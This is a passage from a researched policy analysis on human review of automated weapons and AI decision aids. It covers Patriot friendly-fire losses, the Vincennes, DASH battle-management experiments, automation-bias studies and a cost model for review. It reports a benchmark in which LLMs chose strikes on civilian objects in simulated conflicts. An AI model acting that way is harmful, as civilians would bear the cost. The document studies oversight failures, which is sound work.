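| A second reviewer | Probably, if he looked at the recorded altitude | Probably, if he could stop the firing |
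| Automatic fire | Depends on the rule | Probably the same mistake |

Rogers had first intended to fire when the airliner was 20 miles away, but he gave himself more time by waiting until it was 10 miles away. At 380 knots, the airliner covered that distance in about 95 seconds. During the wait he received false reports that it was descending, so he had worse information when he fired than he had at the start. Another minute would have brought the aircraft within four miles, still climbing, which might have convinced someone that it was not attacking. It would also have left the ship very little chance to defend itself if the aircraft had been an F-14. Crowe held that Rogers had to act before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles, partly to stay out of range of any missiles it carried.

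Fortune (2024) reported that Houthi fire had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide, so the Gettysburg's crew may have thought they had even less time. But the jets had been in the air for a while, and some of the crew had known about the faults for weeks. A short call to ask the carrier which aircraft were still coming in to land would probably have helped more than another minute looking at the same screen. The best time to arrange that check was at the shift change, before the first shot.

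A better display would probably have helped on the Vincennes. Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large screens, and Crowe wanted them to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Rogers kept his own screen on the gunboats, so he might not have seen this information himself, but his adviser or someone else could have seen it and contradicted the coordinator. The Gettysburg's crew needed a display that warned them IFF was unreliable. Without that warning, a larger and clearer "unknown" label would have shown the same error.

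The Vincennes had a second reviewer, the regional commander, who approved Rogers's plan to fire. But he had no usable data link, so he knew only what the ship told him. The captain of the Sides, or the adviser with the altitude on his console, could have given him more information. Crist thought Rogers had removed such a double check by the way he arranged his team. In 2024 the carrier was an excellent second source because it was bringing the jets in to land. The legal officer also saw the friendly symbols, but whoever noticed the mistake still had to reach the person firing, and the officer with the authority to stop the firing had to use that authority.

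Automatic fire would have followed whatever rule the crew set. If the Vincennes had automatically fired at every unidentified aircraft that ignored its warnings and came within 10 miles, it would still have destroyed the airliner. A rule that also required a descent or a military IFF reply on the aircraft's own track would have spared it, because the computers had recorded neither. But that rule could miss a fighter that sent a civilian code and attacked while climbing. On the Gettysburg, automatic fire based on the same faulty identification would probably also have hit friendly jets, possibly including the third one. Patriot, an American land-based missile system, has also shot down friendly aircraft.

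An automatic block on firing is more promising. Eyer says Aegis already queries an aircraft before a launch and prevents the crew from firing if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. But that safeguard relies on the same IFF equipment that was failing on the Gettysburg. A second block could use the carrier's landing radar to prevent a shot at any aircraft on its final approach. This second block would need an override for a real missile following the same path, and the crew would have to know when the link to the carrier was down.

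## Patriot and other automatic air defences

The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg had minutes to identify an aircraft, but some missiles leave only seconds. A missile that flies at 850 metres per second and first appears on radar 20 kilometres away will arrive in about 24 seconds. If the defenders want to destroy it 5 kilometres away, they have to hit it 17.6 seconds after detection. A defending missile that averages 700 metres per second needs 7.1 seconds to get there, so it has to launch within 10.5 seconds of detection. If the software takes 5 seconds to form a reliable track and the launcher needs another 3 to respond, 2.5 seconds remain for human review.

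In that time a person can press a button but can't check anything. If four missiles arrive together, they have about six tenths of a second for each. Automatic fire is then the only workable defence. People can still use their judgement beforehand, when they decide whether to switch the system on, where it may fire and what it should treat as a threat.

### How the weapons detect, classify and fire

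ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American AI policy group, lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under set conditions. Phalanx is a short-range gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. Its radar searches the sky, and its computer works out the speed and course of each object. If something is approaching fast and would hit the ship, the gun turns and fires. The radar tracks both the shells and the target so that the computer can correct the aim.

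The gun selects targets by how they move and does not identify whose they are. The crew decides when to put it in automatic mode and can order it to hold fire, though an attack may be over before anyone does. Its shells are effective only to a kilometre or two, which limits the harm from a false alarm because the gun can hit an aircraft only at very close range.

Patriot has a much longer range. A battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. The software classifies each track by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked with the system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he describes its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve before Patriot fires, while in automatic mode it fires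 unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

Engineers took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very little else flies there, and a missile that got through could have destroyed a city. Patriot works lower down, among friendly jets and airliners. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. He also complains that the automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, giving operators few chances to influence the software's decisions as it works.

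When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting Iraq's Scud missiles was too fast and complex for people to control step by step. Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft, but no Patriot hit one, and the Army came to trust the mode.

### Patriot's record in Iraq

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles, which follow a predictable curve once their motors burn out. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriots had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, a Central Command spokeswoman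 said Patriots had not fired at six other missiles because of where they were going to land.

This is a good record, but nine missiles are a small sample. A system that stopped only three in four would have about an 8% chance of stopping nine in a row. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, quoted in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), pointed out that Iraq had fired no Scuds, only slower missiles that were easier to hit. She added that Patriots could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board replied in effect that the ballistic missiles were still fairly hard to intercept, because they had a short range and the coalition wanted to hit them high up in case they carried chemical weapons.

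In the same 30 days, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. These were 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%, but only about one aircraft for every 20,500 coalition flights. The board estimated that friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1. With about 60 Patriot units watching 41,000 flights, the units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the software made one dangerous mistake per million observations, three million observations would produce about three mistakes.

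The danger also ran the other way, since an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. An IFF query brought no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and launched, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, describes a combination of faults:

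- **Classification.** Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the missiles that Iraq was likely to use.
- **The aircraft's IFF.** It had passed a check on the ground, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The most likely cause was a loss of power, and some power failures set off no warning in the cockpit.
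- **The battery's IFF.** Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery's equipment.
- **The network.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they did not have the wider picture of the airspace.
- **Training.** The Army had taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised little with false alarms.

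Accounts differ on how automatic this engagement was. The inquiry called the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that the crew were working apart from their headquarters, not that the software fired by itself. The British summary states that the crew launched the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode, though it does not name the mode. Hawley attributes both of the 2003 losses to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board calls the operating procedure "largely automatic". The British account is the most detailed and rests on witness statements, so a person probably launched the missile. But the crew had been taught to trust the classification and had no other air picture to compare it with, so their approval added very little.

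US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). However, the rules themselves contributed to the shootdown. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile, which could have destroyed the battery's radar and killed the people around it. Tighter criteria would have spared the crew the choice between firing and waiting, at some risk of missing an unexpected type of missile.

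### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before each launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley's account differs from Central Command's, which appears in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004):

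| | Hawley | Central Command |
|---|---|---|
| What the software tracked | A ballistic missile that did not exist, because of radar interference | The jet, which two batteries and a command centre took for a missile |
| What the command centre ordered | "Bring your launchers to ready" | The launch of two missiles |
| What fired | The first available launcher, automatically | Patriot batteries, on the centre's order |
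| Discipline | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order | No disciplinary action |

In Hawley's version, the officer meant only to prepare to fire. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries would fire automatically as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that steers itself onto the target at the end of its flight. It searched for the ballistic missile, found none and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

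The two versions are closer than they look, because Hawley concedes that the order to make the launchers ready amounted to an order to fire, and an investigator could have recorded it as one. Interference would also explain how anyone could mistake a jet for a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary does not explain. Hawley wrote 14 years later and was arguing a case, but he had studied the incidents for the Army. If he is right, the second look failed because the officer misunderstood what the machine would do next.

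In Central Command's version, a second battery reported the missile seconds after the first, and everyone became "increasingly confident". Suppose there are 4,000 friendly aircraft for each missile, and a battery is 10,000 times as likely to report a missile when one is there as when none is. One report then makes the chance of a real missile about 71%, and a second, independent report would raise it above 99.9%. But if the same interference would produce both reports, the chance is still 71%, and the crews were counting the same evidence twice.

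Neither account explains what part the jet's IFF played. If the track was false, a query aimed at its position would have received no answer even with the jet's IFF working. The time available is also unclear, although the second battery's report came within seconds of the first.

### Why Hawley distrusts supervision

After the war, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, then home to the Army's air defence school, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, whose laboratory took up the question, doubts that anyone can do so reliably. People cannot watch a quiet screen closely for hours. Because the software does the routine work, they also lose track of what is happening around them and get less practice. They notice anything odd later and take longer to act. They are also less inclined to check the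 software after it has made a long run of correct decisions.

An operator needs considerable skill to overrule software within a minute, and wars provide little practice. If each of the 11 engagements in 2003 involved only one unit, more than four fifths of the 62 American and allied units never fired. Simulators help, but trainers find it hard to prepare people for extreme situations. Hawley therefore argues that more automation requires more expertise, but the Army shortened training and used less experienced crews after 1991. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He writes that officials have claimed "positive human control" when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console.

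Two losses are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, but Hawley also draws on research into other automated systems, such as aircraft controls. He had raised the same concerns in a 1992 paper, before the losses. The British inquiry supports him on the crew's training.

Nobody has published how many false tracks the crews rejected. A 2004 article, copied in the AI Incident Database, quotes Riggs, a reporter who spent time in a Patriot command post during the war. He said the screens showed ballistic missiles that did not exist or were really American aircraft. Once, a representative of Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" He may have prevented another loss, but he was a specialist who knew about the problem rather than a tired operator looking at the same screen.

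Hawley would keep the automatic mode. He accepts that many ballistic missiles arriving at once would overwhelm people, and that operators who interfere too much could let some through. He asks for crews who accept that the software can be wrong and have trained on hard cases, and for a development process that lets engineers redesign a system after testing it with users. He points to aircraft carrier decks and air traffic control as places where people stay wary for years, though he admits this is hard to copy.

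### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile can easily hit before permission is given, so the rule prevented mistaken shots largely by accepting that real missiles could get through. Hawley thinks the rule took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested in that war. In 2017 the Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot.

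The Army added checks to the chain of decisions before a launch and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors now teach crews to ask why the system has classified a track as it has. But in 2017 Hawley found that training was not much longer, that people still left the job before they had mastered it, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

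The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. This would help with aircraft, where there is often time to check a target, but much less with ballistic missiles. A system could require approval for aircraft and fire automatically at ballistic missiles, but that would not have saved White, because the software had identified his aircraft as a missile.

Better information would help in both cases without taking up time during an attack. The board called for safe corridors for returning aircraft, better data links between air defence systems and repairs to the encrypted IFF. It was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the IFF, which had performed badly in many exercises. British reviewers asked for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. With such a warning, the Tornado's crew would have known to follow the existing procedure for aircraft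 without IFF.

### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current Directive 3000.09, normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against fast or massed attacks. The 2012 version also allowed these weapons. A weapon protecting a base may be elsewhere on a network. The current directive also exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

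The exemption still excludes people as targets, but a crewed jet presumably counts as equipment, so this limit would not have protected the Tornado or the F/A-18. Exempt weapons must also undergo realistic testing, and their displays must clearly show "what actions operators need to perform and which actions the system will perform". A display that met this standard in 2003 would have shown the officer that a launcher would fire once it was made ready.

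The policy exempts a weapon from the senior review partly on the condition that an operator supervises it, which is the safeguard Hawley distrusts most. The exemption is still defensible, because the review concerns permission to build and introduce a weapon, and three officials in Washington could not supervise a shot any better than the crew. But the policy's reliance on operators is a reason to test them as strictly as the software, including with unexpected false tracks.

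Just Security notes that some weapons capable of acting autonomously are semi-autonomous only because of military policy. Patriot is a clear example, since operators can change its status with a switch. Weaver (2026) reported that President Trump had ordered the military to adopt AI faster. His June memorandum set a 3 September deadline for updating the directive, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early December 2026.

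### Two losses in Kuwait

People can make the same kind of mistake without automatic fire. In early March 2026, at the start of the Iran war, a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles at American F-15E fighters and hit all three, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Israel National News. The crews ejected safely. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) also cites sources who called the incident Kuwaiti friendly fire.

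If these reports are right, a human pilot misidentified the jets and fired. The three hits probably came from a single mistaken belief rather than three separate errors, so they don't show how often pilots make such mistakes. They also don't show that software would have done better, since it might have used the same faulty information. But they are a good reason not to take a person's decision to fire as proof that someone has identified the target.

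On 1 March, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait. They had been sheltering in bunkers since 7 a.m. and went back to work after a loudspeaker announced the all-clear at about 9:38. About 20 minutes later, the drone came through the roof of their command post. Radar had not detected it and no alarm had sounded, according to *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (The Straits Times, 2026), an Associated Press account of the Army's investigation.

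The drone would still have been about 60 kilometres away when the all-clear came, assuming it flew at 50 metres per second, a plausible speed for a propeller-driven drone. Anyone who had known about it would have had 20 minutes to send the soldiers back to the bunkers. But there was no track, so a reviewer had nothing to examine and an automatic weapon had no target. Even with a track, the nearest Patriot battery would have been poorly equipped to shoot down drones.

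An empty radar screen is good evidence of an empty sky only if the radar would have detected a threat. Suppose a radar detects 95% of ballistic missiles but only 30% of low-flying drones. An empty screen then reduces the odds that a missile is approaching to 5% of their earlier value, but reduces the odds of a drone only to about 70%. Additional sensors, such as cameras or microphones that listen for engines, might detect a drone that the radar missed.

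CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports the Army's conclusion that "every effort" was made to prevent the deaths. Commanders had moved the unit to a commercial port to spread out their forces, and the Army judged that Iran would be less likely to strike there. Soldiers dispute the Army's conclusion. They told CBS News they had seen intelligence placing the port on an Iranian target list, and one survivor complained to Congress that the post had "no dedicated protection" against drones. Commanders decided to move the unit during the build-up to the war, when there was still time to review the decision.

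## Experiments on people reviewing machine advice

Experiments can compare the decisions people make with software, the decisions they make without it, and the software's output alone. Nobody can make these comparisons for the Minab strike or the shootdowns, because those events can't be rerun. Few of the experiments involve military staff, and those that do have mostly measured speed.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

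In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In about two weeks, software companies write AI tools for one part of battle management, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a control centre, test them in a simulated fight. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, describes the first sprint. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then through a similar one with the new software. The first three sprints gave these results:

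| Sprint | Task | Speed and number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and permitted | Decisions seven times as fast with the tools, and three times as many valid solutions | Software errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Software: 10 plans in about 8 seconds. People: 3 in about 16 minutes | Software errors on a par with people's, with one tool about 70% valid |
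| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write plans involving several services | Software: under a minute. People: about 19 minutes | Best tool: 97% workable. People: 48% |

The times for DASH 2 come from Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By his figures, the software was 120 times as fast per batch of plans, but an official statement in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) gives the gain as 16 times. The two figures may cover different parts of the work.

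More options help only if someone can sort them. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. At a minute each, a battle manager would need five hours to check one problem's solutions. The software ranked its proposals, so he could look at just the top three, but if each had a 70% chance of being workable and the errors were independent, all three would be workable only about 34% of the time. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), a single correction would have raised the software's share of workable solutions from 70% to over 90%.

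Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the errors were subtle. He gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, which looks sensible unless the reviewer knows both the weapon and the forecast.

DASH 3 produced the most impressive figures, reported in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. But they compare the best tool (97%) with the people in general (48%), and a comparison with the best human team would have been fairer. The people also worked under unusual difficulties. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the project, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately put participants under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. Participants had about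 20 pages of new material to absorb and often forgot or misremembered it. The company with the best tool had reformatted all its spreadsheets and rewritten the briefing so that the software could use them.

DASH 3 also provides little evidence on whether developers had solved the cloud problem. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff manually announced effects such as closed airfields. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that writing such plans is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

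The Air Force scored the DASH 3 plans itself, and its research laboratory collected the DASH 2 data on people's performance and workload. The Air Force has the expertise to judge an air plan, but it is also promoting the programme. The published accounts don't say whether the scorers knew which plans came from a machine. In DASH 1, the battle managers always worked without the tools first, so some of their later improvement may have come from practice.

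The published quality figures describe the software's own plans, which is the larger gap for the question of review. They do not show how many bad plans the battle managers rejected, or how many good ones they made worse. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", which suggests that people improved them, but a test of review needs to measure by how much.

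Later experiments have not filled the gap. In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tool in one exercise. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports an officer saying that his team completed five or six tasks in the time one used to take, but the analysis was still under way and there was no figure for workable plans. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that a further sprint freed up operators' mental resources, but it does not give the measurements either.

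### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other available evidence contradicts it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. Before the Minab strike, staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated records, which exposed them to omission errors.

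Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and two colleagues demonstrated both kinds of error in a simple flight simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that they divided 80 students into two groups and gave one group a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Both groups had the same instruments, which were always right. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the students without it.

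The computer did help when it worked. Skitka's report *Automation* gives 88.67% accuracy with the aid and 83.68% without it. If these figures cover the events on which the aid was right, as the report indicates, the aid raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points on those events and lowered it by 38 points on events it failed to announce. Counting only those two kinds of event, the aid would improve overall accuracy if it missed fewer than about one in nine. This calculation treats all events as equally important, but on a warship the missed event may be a missile.

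Professional pilots also made such errors. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots accustomed to highly automated cockpits, the pilots often "remembered" confirming signals that had not been there. The Vincennes crew's memory of a descending aircraft was a similar mistake, although in that case the false report came from a person. Such false memories make interviews after an incident poor evidence of how carefully somebody checked.

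### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how people respond to advice in a military task. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked them to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants first answered alone. Some then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters varied how competent they said the AI or analyst was.

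People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the described competence of the adviser also made a difference. Changing an answer to follow a good adviser is reasonable when the picture is unclear, but it becomes automation bias when people give up a correct answer for a wrong one.

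The result suggests that a short introduction to AI could make reviewers worse, by teaching them enough to be impressed but too little to recognise errors. However, Horowitz and Kahn did not train anyone. They compared people who already differed in knowledge and who may also have differed in other ways. The participants were members of the public, who had no weapon to fire and no superior waiting for their decision.

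*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) extends the comparison to the US Military Academy at West Point. It presents its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The military participants judged AI more accurately than the general public and were less susceptible to the bias. This encouraging result weakens any argument that simply applies findings about students to officers, but academy training is a favourable case. The paper also notes that military AI can cause harm through senior commanders' decisions, which an experiment on individuals does not capture, and suggests testing teams in the laboratory.

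### Two people at the same screen

Armed forces often respond to doubts about one reviewer by adding another. Suppose one person misses 40% of the problems that a machine fails to report. If a second, equally good reviewer checked independently, both would miss only 16% of them.

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid had not flagged, and as likely to follow its directives when other information contradicted them. A parallel study found that automation bias also persisted in crews of professional pilots.

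The second crew member therefore did not act as an independent check. Both had the same aid, and each may have assumed the other was watching the instruments.

These experiments tested two people in a cockpit, not a targeting staff with days to work. They do not show that group review is useless, since an analyst with the satellite image and a colleague with the school register would be two sources. Two analysts with the same database entry are close to being one source, and the experiments show that a second person's approval based on the same evidence should not count as a second check until somebody has tested it.

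### When people and AI do worse together

The most serious evidence against human review comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments dating from 2020 to mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 of a standard deviation. The loss was concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options, as most military reviewers do.

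In one experiment, the task was to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. People alone judged 55% of the reviews correctly, AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. People did better with the AI's help, but they overruled it often enough to do worse than the AI alone.

A little arithmetic shows how easily this happens. Suppose software is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects half of its 100 mistakes but wrongly overrules 10% of its correct answers. He gains 50 correct answers and loses 90, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. In general, if the software is right with probability p, and the reviewer rejects a share c of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones, review improves accuracy only if

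c × (1 − p) > f × p.

The more accurate the software, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on its results. If the software is 70% accurate, like the tool in DASH 2, a reviewer who catches half its mistakes can wrongly reject up to 21% of its correct answers before review adds more errors than it removes. For the best DASH 3 tool, which was 97% accurate, the limit is about 1.5%.

Adding the AI usually did help when people alone were better than the AI. In a bird identification task, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, perhaps because the people knew the subject well enough to tell when to trust the AI. People and AI together also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, though few experiments tested creative tasks. This is mildly encouraging for the people in DASH who used the software's plans as a first draft.

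How far the finding applies to a military decision depends on the alternative. People working with AI usually do better than people working alone, so an army that will not let software choose targets by itself still has reason to give its analysts the software. If the army is considering automatic action, the relevant comparison is with AI alone, and the army can't assume that adding a reviewer will make the decisions more accurate.

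Accuracy also counts all errors equally, which commanders should not do. Suppose the 1,000 cases above are proposed strikes, and 100 of them would hit civilian buildings. The reviewer spares 50 civilian buildings and turns down 90 genuine targets. That lowers accuracy, but many of those targets will still be there the next day, while nobody can undo a strike on a civilian building. With incoming missiles, wrongly rejecting a target may be the worse error, because dismissing 90 real missiles could lose the ship.

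A military reviewer may also have evidence the software lacks, whereas the person and the AI judging a hotel review had the same text. The meta-analysis gives little reason to expect much from reviewers who look only at the software's inputs.

### Tests of LLM advice

Most experiments in the meta-analysis predate the widespread use of LLMs. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) tested an LLM as a source of advice for image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force. Their system runs on a laptop without an internet connection. It searches the air force's manual for passages relevant to a question, gives them to the LLM and records which page each came from.

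Four analysts answered ten multiple-choice questions with the manual beside them, and the system answered the same ten. Both scored 8 out of 10, but the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average and the system took 7.1. The analysts never used the system. They also wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated its mental demand at 6 out of 7, so that a later study could measure whether the AI makes the work less demanding.

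This is a useful start, and Dantas and colleagues present it as a pilot. With so few questions, a system that was right only 60% of the time would still score eight or more out of ten about 17% of the time. The equal scores also don't show whether the two would do well together. If they tended to miss different questions, both would be wrong on only about 4%, and their disagreements would show which answers to recheck. If they missed the same questions, their agreement on those would give false reassurance and leave the errors uncorrected.

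Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three LLMs (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1) choose actions for countries in 90 simulated conflicts across three regions. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. The models' score for accepting civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late turns.

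No human reviewed these choices, so the benchmark measures the advice a reviewer might receive and not what he would do with it. It used general-purpose models that newer ones have since overtaken, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The difference between the models still matters for review, because a lawyer checking LLaMA's proposals would have faced nearly four times as many civilian strikes as one checking Gemini's. The rise over time also makes review harder, because a reviewer who compares each proposal with the previous one may accept a level of harm he would have refused on the first day.

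### Tested ways to improve review

Asking people to judge a case before they see the machine's advice is one of the better-tested ideas. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people used an AI adviser to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These requirements reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them less.

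The method can also make people too stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded their own view first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. An analyst who has written down "barracks" may defend that answer against a correct warning that the building is a school. Disagreements should therefore go to someone who hasn't committed to either view.

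Showing the sources of an answer seems to work better than explaining it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered questions with an LLM's help. Explanations made them rely more on its answers, both correct and incorrect, while sources reduced their reliance on incorrect ones. This favours page references like those in the Brazilian system over a fluent paragraph of reasoning. But the reviewer needs time to open the source, and at Minab an outdated record would have looked like a current one.

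Statements of uncertainty can help people judge machine advice. In a 2024 experiment on medical questions with 404 participants, Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with an LLM less and answered more accurately when its answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but". Such warnings are useful only if they appear more often when the machine is wrong. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence reliably changed how well people and AI performed together.

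Training has had mixed results. In the crew experiment, instruction about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, probably because a trained person can check a wrong recommendation but has no prompt to look for an event the machine never reports. Experiencing failures may help more than instruction. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, exposed some of 24 participants in a simulated control room to wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked the machine's advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely.

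Holding people accountable is an easier remedy, but the evidence for it is also mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on the pilots they tested. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka and her colleagues reduced both kinds of error among students by holding them accountable for their accuracy.

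## How to choose between review and automatic action

Review prevents some false alarms, but it takes time, and a real threat can get through while people are still checking. Leaving aside what the reviewers cost, it pays when

false alarms prevented × cost of each > misses added × cost of each.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. The rule requires the miss and false alarm rates of both, the benefit of right decisions and the harm from wrong ones, and the prior probability of a failure.

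### An example with 100 tracks

Suppose an air defence system is following 100 tracks. If it fires automatically, it stops all hostile tracks but also hits 20% of the friendly ones, which here include civilian tracks. Human review cuts that to 5%, but the delay lets 2% of the hostile tracks through. The fractions below are averages over many such days.

| | 95 hostile, 5 friendly | 5 hostile, 95 friendly |
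|---|---|---|
| Friendly tracks hit by automatic fire | 1 | 19 |
| Friendly tracks hit after review | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| False alarms that review prevents | 0.75 | 14.25 |
| Misses that the delay adds | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Review pays | only if a false alarm costs over about 2.5 times a miss | unless a miss costs over about 142 times a false alarm |

The quality of the software and of the reviewers is the same in both columns, and only the traffic differs. A commander therefore can't decide which arrangement to use from a test of the software alone.

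He doesn't need to know the exact share of hostile tracks either, only which side of the break-even point it is on. Review pays if

C_F / C_M > (H / F) × d / (a − r),

where C_F and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss, H and F are the numbers of hostile and friendly tracks, d is the share of hostile tracks that get through because of the delay, and a and r are the shares of friendly tracks hit under automatic fire and under review. Here the last fraction is 0.02/0.15, or about 0.13. If both errors cost the same, review pays until about 88% of the tracks are hostile. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the limit drops to about 43%.

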